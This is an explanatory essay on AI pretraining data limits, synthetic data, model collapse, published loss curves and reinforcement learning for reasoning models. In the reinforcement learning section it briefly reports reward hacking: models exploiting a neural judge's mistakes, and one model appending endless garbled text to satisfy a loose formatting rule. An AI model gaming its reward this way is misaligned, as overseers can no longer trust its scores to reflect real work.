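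The experiment is good but very small. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a million times as much computation. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, so even the 2019 collection would have been large enough. The 12-fold gain therefore measures the quality of the text and provides almost no evidence about running out of it. The tests may also overstate the gain from newer collections, because a classifier that selects educational pages picks text that resembles exam questions.

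Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less in large models. A small model has limited capacity, so removing low-quality text helps it, while a large one can absorb nearly everything and separate the good from the bad during training. They also think the computation figure understates the value of the recipes. Much of the research on model design aimed to make huge training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP doesn't need that help.

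The more of the web a developer filters out, the more often it has to reuse the rest. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered collection could beat one pass over a collection ten times larger, provided the researchers adjusted the training settings. It argues that filtering remains worthwhile at any budget, and proposes setting the number of repeats document by document, so that the best pages appear most often. Patel and Han cite newer evidence that dozens of passes over filtered data do worse than training on a larger, dirtier collection. Both findings can be right because they concern different amounts of repetition. Frontier companies train for so long relative to model size that they may well have to repeat heavily filtered data too many times for it to beat the larger collection.

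Patel and Han write that a fixed body of text can be curated only so much. If so, selecting better text can't improve pretraining much further on its own. They also write that the main source of gains would stall if model-written text turned out to be of limited use, though they had not tested such text and had no particular reason to think it would fail.

### Having models write the text

Developers make synthetic data in two main ways. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, distinguishes them by where the content comes from. Developers can ask a large model to write textbooks or exercises from its own knowledge, but this is expensive, and the result carries over the model's habits and gaps. They can also have a small model rewrite an existing web page as, for example, an encyclopedia entry or a set of questions and answers. Rewriting costs less and covers as many subjects as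 the web does.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives an unusually clear account of rewriting, and attributes the company's interest in it to the "increasingly limited availability of high-quality human data." A model rewrites each document in varied styles and from different points of view. It rewrites long documents in pieces, with the earlier pieces in view so that the whole stays coherent. A further check compares the meaning of each new passage with that of its source.

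To see whether this was better than plain repetition, the team trained an early version of the model on the same encyclopedia text in three ways and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

Most of the gain came from the first rewrite, and nine more versions added only 1.6 points. The test showed that rewriting text works better than repeating it, but not how close rewriting comes to using fresh text, because there was no comparison with ten times as much fresh text. Moonshot rewrote each large collection at most twice, and its researchers still described scaling up the method as an open problem, because rewriting can introduce mistakes and may not suit every subject.

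For their coding model, Alibaba's programmers had a larger model write questions and answers based on Common Crawl pages, and allowed it to skip pages that were too poor to use. When they tried turning pages into Wikipedia-style articles instead, the articles sometimes contained made-up references and web addresses, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026).

By 2026, Arcee and its partners had generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens in all. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens were rewritten web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists open training sets totaling about 21.6 terabytes. Only a quarter of that is the collection of web and question-answering text, and the rest includes worked mathematics, reasoning about code, planning, games and rewrites. File sizes are not the same as shares of training, but this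 mix would have been unusual in 2022, when training sets were mostly web pages.

Rewriting a page to present the same fact in different ways seems to help a model recall that fact when a question is worded in a new way. The rewritten text contains no facts beyond those in the page and in the model that rewrote it. In mathematics and programming, developers can also use a program to check a model's answers and discard the wrong ones, which adds information the model lacked.

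### Does training on model output ruin a model?

The best-known objection to synthetic data comes from a paper by Shumailov and colleagues, published in Nature in July 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained the next model on text the first had generated, and repeated this for several generations. The text got steadily worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse.

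When models are trained on other models' output, rare words and unusual facts eventually disappear because of sampling. Each model's output contains slightly fewer of them than the text it was trained on, so the next model trains on fewer still. Each generation also adds its own errors to the ones it inherited.

The result depends on throwing the human text away. In the same study, keeping 10% of the original data made the decline much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) showed why in a simple statistical model. Say that learning from one batch of data adds an error of size v. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, the errors add up to nv after n generations. If it trains on the human text together with everything written so far, the newest batch is a shrinking share of the total, and the error is at most

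v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65v. After ten generations the error is 10v in the first case and 1.55v in the second. Their experiments with small language models went the same way. The loss rose when new text replaced old and did not when it was added.

This answers the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it doesn't show that synthetic text helps. Kang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does by training more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of ordinary and synthetic text. Rewritten web text alone was no better than ordinary web text. With large training sets, models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Textbooks that a model had written from scratch did worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the predicted signs of collapse. Rewritten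 text, the kind of synthetic data that developers use most, showed none of these signs.

The newest large models fit that finding. Qwen3 and Trinity Large each trained on trillions of synthetic tokens and performed well. Neither developer published a version trained on human text alone, so outsiders can't tell how much the synthetic text helped or hurt. DeepSeek filters mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data to reduce the risk of collapse. Developers can identify and check text written by their own models, but they have no such control over the machine-written pages that other people post online, which make up a growing part of every new crawl.

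### Has the shortage arrived?

Developers who publish their figures have not run out of text. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are a ninth of Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable stock and a third of its lowest. They lack good text, particularly text dense with facts or careful reasoning, and have spent heavily on extracting, sorting and rewriting text to make up for it. The weak reading of the data forecast, that unused human text becomes scarce, is so far true only of the best text.

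The closed companies may be much nearer the limit. Nesov's guess implies 170 trillion tokens, which is within Epoch AI's range for all usable text. A company training on that much would have to repeat text, generate its own, or accept lower-quality pages. Yet the loss of OpenAI's models fell faster in 2026 than in the years before. If the company had reached a hard limit on useful data, the loss should have fallen more slowly, unless better methods hid the effect.

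That counts against the strong version of the forecast, that progress stops when the text runs out, but does not yet refute it, because no company has shown that it used most of the text first. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing, alongside its loss curve, how many different human-written tokens its latest model was trained on and how many times each was repeated.

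## Has pretraining stopped improving models?

In late 2024, reports from inside the largest AI companies suggested that their bigger models had improved less than they expected. If so, there was a second worry besides running out of text, because pretraining was already producing smaller gains regardless of how much text remained.

### The reports of late 2024

The Information published the first account, about OpenAI's next large model, Orion, on 9 November 2024. Employees who had tried Orion said it improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some doubted that it was any better at coding. But Altman had told staff months earlier that Orion matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training.

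Four days later Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, that Google's next Gemini model was disappointing people inside the company, and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest announced model. Both stories relied on the impressions of unnamed sources, and neither gave a loss figure.

On 11 November Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He told the agency that the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that now "everyone is looking for the next thing". His view carried weight because he had done as much as anyone to establish the method. He had also left OpenAI that May and started a company, Safe Superintelligence, which he said was working on an alternative.

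### What Sutskever expected instead

A month later, Sutskever gave his "peak data" speech at the NeurIPS research conference in Vancouver. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said. He reasoned that chips and computing clusters keep improving, but the supply of text is not growing because there is only one internet.

Sutskever said people were already trying agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers in place of pretraining. He also showed a graph of brain weight against body weight, on which most mammals lie on one straight line but the ancestors of humans lie on a steeper one. Brain size had therefore scaled differently at least once in biology, and he thought AI researchers might also find a different way to scale.

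All three methods he listed became central to the field. They were fairly safe choices, because OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, that September. He gave no dates or quantities.

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was going back to research, "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Some listeners took this as a forecast of a stall, and a few days later he corrected them on X. He wrote that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements and that "in particular, it won't stall", but that something important would still be missing.

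That post makes it hard to count him among those who forecast a stall. He claimed that one source of gains would diminish and others would take over, and that even the old source would not run out soon. His remark about a plateau is the exception, because it described something that had already happened and can be compared with figures OpenAI and Anthropic have since published.

### The denials

Altman answered the reports in mid-November 2024 by posting "there is no wall". Amodei said on Lex Fridman's podcast the same week that scaling would probably continue, though he admitted that nobody had a theory of why it worked. He mentioned a shortage of data as one thing that could stop it, but expected companies to get around the shortage with model-written data and reasoning.

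Both men were talking about progress in general, so their denials don't contradict Sutskever as directly as the press coverage implied. Anthropic's released models were improving when Amodei spoke, but loss figures the company published two years later show no improvement in their pretraining loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its successor (usually called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

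### GPT-4.5 and the old base models

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman called it "a giant, expensive model" and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. OpenAI did not publish how much computation it used to train the model. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder who had left the company, estimated that it was roughly ten times the amount used for GPT-4.

The launch announcement compared it with GPT-4o, the company's standard chat model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

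| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| School mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, sometimes by a wide margin, so a larger pretraining run still produced a better model. But the small reasoning model beat GPT-4.5 on everything except factual recall. GPT-4.5 also cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o per token read and 15 times as much per token written. OpenAI stopped selling it to developers that July. Reviewers were lukewarm, and many took the model as confirmation of the reports from November.

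GPT-4.5 looks better in a later comparison. Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that it scores 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. The larger pretraining run therefore added about 10 points, while the work that led from GPT-4o to o3 added about 22, which gave companies in 2025 a clear reason to spend on the latter.

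OpenAI seems to have kept using old base models for a long time. The best public sign is its own loss figures, which are 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3. One would expect figures this close if all three started from the same base model or slightly different versions of it.

Only outsiders have made stronger claims. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip and AI industries, wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not finished a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely released model since GPT-4o in May 2024. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, calls it "basically common knowledge" that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI has not confirmed either account.

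### OpenAI's loss figures

Outsiders could say little more than this until November 2026, when Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed set of files from OpenAI's codebase that the company held out of training. Losses are in natural-logarithm units per token, so a loss of 0.91 means the model gave the true token a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 40%.

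The first two rows below give rounded values from Pachocki's post, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other rows come from 机器之心's account of the two companies' charts.

| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
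| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The gap of seven percentage points between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra means more than it may look, because most tokens in a program are easy and both models get them right. The average moves only when a model improves on the hard ones. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. He gives no formula for which abilities appear at which loss, and his expectation seems to rest on what happened at earlier levels.

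### Two straight lines

In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted the figures with two straight lines that meet at a break, which the best fit puts in February 2026. The slope is 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 after it, or 7.1 times as steep. 机器之心 gives METR's range for that ratio as roughly 4 to 10. Cotra and Denain left the unreleased model out of the fit.

A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 6.8 years at the old rate and just under one year at the new one. The gap of 0.029 between GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model is 16 months' progress at the old rate and about ten weeks' at the new one. If the new rate held, OpenAI would reach 0.70 early in 2027 and 0.68 a month or two later. At the old rate it would not reach those levels until 2028 or 2029, so the dispute will be easy to check.

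The first slope, 0.022 a year, is less solid than it looks because it averages a large drop at the very start with a long stretch that was almost flat. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is more than three and a half years' worth at that rate, and then by only 0.008 over the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3.

### Could the break be an artefact?

Choosing the breakpoint that best fits the data will nearly always produce a break that looks good. At least seven of the chart's 13 models came out before February 2026, so the steep line is fitted to six points at most. Some of those models probably share a base model, so there are probably even fewer independent measurements.

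Comparing the lowest loss OpenAI had reached at a few dates avoids the need for a fitted break. That loss fell by 0.034 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, or 0.017 a year, and by 0.115 between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or 0.067 a year. The annual rate of improvement therefore rose fourfold, which is at the bottom of METR's range. This is smaller than the sevenfold estimate because GPT-4.5 had already made part of the improvement a year before the break, and OpenAI's next base models did not keep it. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Improvement still accelerated by this measure, but probably by less than seven times.

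A more serious problem is that every figure comes from OpenAI's code, and developers have been training their models on more and more code. A model could get much better at predicting OpenAI's files and hardly better at anything else. Toby Ord has raised this objection, and Ivanov tested it on 19 openly released reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov measured the loss of their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, using only documents written after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one of the three did well on the others, which suggests that code is a reasonable stand-in for other kinds of text.

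This is only a suggestion, because Ivanov's mixtures each combine three datasets, and the agreement was weaker between single datasets, which is what OpenAI has. The test also compares models with one another, so it might not detect a change of emphasis inside one company between 2025 and 2026.

Contamination could occur even if the test files never leaked into the training data. Later models may have trained on public code that resembles OpenAI's, or on code written by earlier OpenAI models, which the company's engineers now use for much of their work. A base model with more recent training data also knows more recent software libraries. If the test files use those libraries, part of the drop in 2026 just reflects newer knowledge after a long period on old base models. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Ord suspects that the shape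 of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement, but the blog's author doubts this.

OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. If the new method turns the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so a loss of 0.904 on the new tokens would equal 0.859 on the old ones. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05, rather than the 0.006 shown in the chart. This kind of error would make progress in the flat years look smaller than it was, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the method again.

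Choices made at the end of a training run can also affect the loss. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki lists several ways a developer could make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, such as changing how the size of adjustments to the model shrinks in the last stage of pretraining. Kaplan was concerned about companies evading a limit, but the same choices may have differed for innocent reasons between OpenAI's 2023 and 2026 models.

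These objections deserve consideration, and two or three together might explain much of the change. They could explain all of it only by a remarkable coincidence. The best check is a measurement from a second company.

### What other companies' figures show

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve back to Claude 1. Anthropic uses its own test text and units, so its losses are much lower numbers than OpenAI's, and only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Both companies happened to release a model in March 2023 and another in late February 2025.

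| Company | March 2023 | February 2025 | Best released model, late 2026 | Internal model, November 2026 | Speed of fall after February 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.91 (GPT-4) | 0.876 (GPT-4.5) | 0.761 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 0.732 | about 4 times |
| Anthropic | 0.313 (Claude 1) | 0.279 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 0.237 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 0.225 | about 1.5 times |

The last column uses released models only. Anthropic's curve steepens much less than OpenAI's, mainly because it was less flat to begin with. Anthropic's loss fell by 11% in the first period, while OpenAI's fell by 4%. Within 2026, loss has fallen fastest among Anthropic's unreleased models, from 0.238 in August to 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November.

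Google has published no loss figures, only statements. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in December 2024 that "the low-hanging fruit is gone" and that progress would get harder, though he did not expect a wall. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the Gemini project's leaders, credited better pretraining as well as better post-training. He wrote that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Vinyals was praising his own company's product on launch day, but he made a specific claim about pretraining, a few months before OpenAI's curve turned. Gemini 3 also went to the top of Epoch AI's capability index, slightly ahead of GPT-5.2.

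In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model that used 288 billion parameters on every token. A month later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed it because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. After GPT-4.5, Behemoth is probably the clearest example of a very large training run whose results did not justify its cost.

### Why did the loss start falling faster?

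gw's explanation for OpenAI's curve is that the company got stuck and then got unstuck. In this account OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up, while its researchers went on finding improvements and its stock of chips went on growing. Around March 2026 it finished a model known inside the company as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Several larger runs followed quickly, because the chips were already there. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the explanation to beat.

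If gw is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and will not last. OpenAI's loss should then return to roughly its average pace from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about 0.04 a year. The comparison with Anthropic gives gw a good deal of support, since Anthropic had no two-year failure and accelerated only mildly. But gw's explanation doesn't account for that mild acceleration, since nobody has suggested that Anthropic was recovering from anything.

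Size alone cannot explain the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If Karpathy's estimate is right, OpenAI used ten times GPT-4's computation to train GPT-4.5 and got a fall of 0.034. At that rate, getting from GPT-4.5 to Astra would have taken more than 2,000 times GPT-4.5's computation, which nobody has. Perhaps GPT-4.5 was an unusually poor run. Magic, a company that trains coding models, has published a series of four runs in which the same increase in computation produced a larger fall.

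In Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), each run uses about ten times the computation of the one before, and loss on private code falls from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 (drops of 10%, 9% and 4%). Even if every tenfold increase in computation cut loss by 10%, OpenAI would have needed about 22 times GPT-4.5's computation, or around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about four times Nesov's guess for the strongest models of 2026, so OpenAI must have improved its data, methods or both.

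Anthropic's disclosures support the same conclusion. On the day Kaplan published the curve, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less. Nesov's guess is therefore at least ten times too high for those models, and so is the amount of text it implied for a given model size. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, although it would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

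Magic's own results show how much pretraining could still improve. Its third training run matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on private code with one forty-eighth of the computation, and cost about $500,000. A fourth run, which cost about $4 million, beat every openly available base model on the company's loss tests. Magic estimates that reaching the same result with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million.

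For comparison, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a 48-fold saving would take almost four years.

Magic took more care than most to avoid contamination. Its code tests came from its own repository and from private codebases it bought from other startups. It removed any test document that shared a 96-character string with its training data. It also prepared the test papers with different software from what it used for training, in case the models had learned the quirks of the training software.

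But the saving varies widely by subject. Compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it is 127-fold on worked mathematics problems but only 21-fold on mathematics papers. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the strongest open model on the worked problems, the saving on those problems is 15-fold. Part of the gain on code comes from Magic's choice to give less weight to law, local news and general knowledge.

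Magic attributes the result to tens of small changes in architecture, training method and data whose effects multiplied, but it doesn't separate those effects. Patel and Han did so at a far smaller scale and found that data mattered more. The question remains open for the large companies. Raschka says that plotting OpenAI's losses against training computation instead of time would help settle it.

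### Does a lower loss still make a better model?

The only remaining defense of the strong forecast is that lower loss no longer produces more capable models, even if loss is still falling. GPT-4.5's 10-point lead over GPT-4o is evidence against this for 2025. For 2026, 机器之心 lists Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index next to each model's loss.

| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
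| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (August) | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model (September) | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model (November) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Scores rise as loss falls, up to and including the newest model. Post-training improved over the same months, so pretraining can't explain the whole gain. An internal model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, at 0.238, but scored 3.6 points lower, which shows how much difference post-training can make.

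OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster in 2026, yet the Epoch index shows no speed-up of that size. If loss mattered as much as Pachocki believes, one might expect the index to speed up too. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models differ in how well they turn additional output tokens into better results (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss measures the prediction of a single next token, whereas a benchmark score also depends on how the model uses thousands of tokens of working. The explanation may also be simpler: part of the fall in loss could be specific to code, or gw could have made up a shortfall in OpenAI's base models that post-training had partly compensated for.

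### What survives of "the end of pretraining"

The forecast is wrong if it means that loss would flatten for good. Two companies' loss curves, measured on different text, were still falling in November 2026, and the newest models had the lowest loss. The forecast is also wrong if it means that developers would stop pretraining, since every leading system still starts from a pretrained model.

Sutskever's actual words hold up much better, because he predicted only the end of pretraining "as we know it". The recipe he knew was to train a model ten times larger on the whole web. GPT-4.5 was close to that recipe, and OpenAI soon stopped selling it. The runs that did well afterwards used rewritten text and heavily filtered pages, with training methods that reached the same loss with far less computation. This could be called the end of one kind of pretraining or simply its next version, and since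 his wording fits both descriptions, the forecast was unlikely to be proved wrong.

The remark to Reuters was riskier, but it accurately described OpenAI's released models in November 2024 and for another year after that, except for the costly GPT-4.5. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. There was still some progress. By August 2024 OpenAI was selling GPT-4o, which had a slightly lower loss than GPT-4, for a twelfth of GPT-4's original price per token read and a sixth per token written. Prices are a poor guide to training costs, but the company had evidently chosen to make its models cheaper before making them larger.

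"Plateau" is too strong a word for the industry as a whole from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic's loss stood still for eight months but otherwise kept falling, and Google reported a large gain at the end of the period. The models' abilities also didn't level off when the newspapers said they had. The nearest thing to a pause came earlier, when GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, more than three times as long as any later model has. That pause was over by November 2024. At about the time reasoning models arrived, progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined, so the reports of a wall appeared just as models were improving faster.

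## How much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning probably accounts for most of the lead that OpenAI's o3 had over GPT-4o, since the two models had almost the same pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning made models more likely to reason correctly. It also taught them to make good use of much longer chains of reasoning, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the extra computation used for each answer.

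### How the training works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is one of the fullest public descriptions of reinforcement learning for a language model. It explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek turned a base model into a reasoning model called R1-Zero. The company collected questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems with one correct result and programming tasks with tests to run. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and the program scored every answer as right or wrong. The training then made the tokens of above-average answers slightly more likely and those of below-average answers slightly less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers.

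Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. With one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, the mean score is 0.25. Each right answer beats the mean by 0.75 and each wrong one falls short by 0.25, so the adjustments are +0.75 and −0.25. The method then normalises them by dividing by the standard deviation of the scores:

adjustment = (score − mean) / standard deviation

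The standard deviation here is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, so the final adjustments are +1.73 and −0.58. If only one of the eight answers had been right, its adjustment would have been +2.65, because the method gives more weight to a rare success.

The basic version of the method, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gives every token in an answer the same adjustment. Pointless steps in a correct solution therefore become more likely, along with the useful ones. This matters less over millions of answers, because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

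The model learns nothing from a problem when its answers are all right or all wrong, because every answer's score equals the mean. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, all 16 attempts will fail 85% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, the model will practically never learn from that problem. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

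Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score answers. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems, because a model in training tends to find and exploit the judge's mistakes. Simple rules can fail too. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a loose formatting rule, and their model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer. Mathematics and programming are the easiest subjects to score, which is partly why reasoning models improved there first. Pachocki discusses extending the training to longer tasks and tasks that are harder to check in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

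### A second way to spend computation

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although DeepSeek had not instructed the model to write more. The model began to check its work and try other approaches. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, its answers suddenly got longer and its scores jumped.

Developers can spend computation on reinforcement learning or on each answer. In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the two using charts OpenAI had published with o1. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest, using 100 times as much computation per answer raised the score from about 20% to about 80%.

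Spending on reinforcement learning and spending on longer reasoning depend on each other. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the model it was probably built from. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from being able to make productive use of about 30 times as many tokens. A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, but somebody has to pay for the extra tokens every time the model answers.

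### From o1 to Grok 4

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and withheld most of the details. Four months later, DeepSeek published the method behind its own reasoning models. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on AIME, a math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a majority vote over several answers brought it to 86.7%.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 hours of chip time for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of what it had used for pretraining. The paper also reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. On Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts, reinforcement learning increased ten-thousandfold across the training of the two models, while the AIME score rose from about 26% to 88%.

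In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that the company had used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. That is still one of the few public indications of how much reinforcement learning a leading company does. Other developers have disclosed more. Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model for several thousand steps on 320 chips, starting directly from the base model. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the training of its MAI-Thinking-1 model for steady gains "over many thousands of steps". The largest companies very likely use far more computation than either, but outsiders don't know how much.

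### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

The best-known challenge to reinforcement learning came in April 2025 from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

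1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This measure can reverse a comparison between two models. On a test with two problems, for example, a base model might solve one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve the easier problem 90% of the time and never solve the harder one.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model's average | Average after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
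| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning helps a model find solutions it could already produce and can narrow the range of problems it solves, whereas training on a stronger model's answers could add new methods. *DeepSeekMath* had reported a similar result, in which the training made the most common answer correct more often but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeded.

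One reply is that base models often guess. With 1,000 attempts at a problem whose answer is a small whole number, a model may well get it right by luck. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted a correct answer only if another model also judged the working sound. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

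Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it solved in one set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where guesswork can't realistically produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

The outcome also depends on the task. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) usually found that models solved fewer mathematics problems within 1,024 attempts after reinforcement learning than before it. But on a planning puzzle where the base model rarely succeeded, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. When they sorted solutions by main idea, they found that trained models used fewer ideas per question, but 12.7% of the trained models' answers used an idea missing from the base model's 16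 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all the base model's answers compared every pair, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used a much more efficient search.

If a better method appears after reinforcement learning but in none of 16 answers from the base model, that doesn't prove the training created it. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

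The starting point may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains at both one and 32 attempts when reinforcement learning began from a pretraining checkpoint. It attributes the narrowing elsewhere to models having first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, which left less to gain from reinforcement learning.

Tang and colleagues saw both effects in a single run. The share of problems their trillion-parameter model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single attempt kept climbing. They concluded that reinforcement learning first brings out dormant abilities and then makes them reliable, but cannot take a model beyond its knowledge from pretraining. A larger base model raised that limit. On AIME, the trillion-parameter model reached 89% after 3,600 steps, while one about a tenth of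 the size reached only 72% after 5,200.

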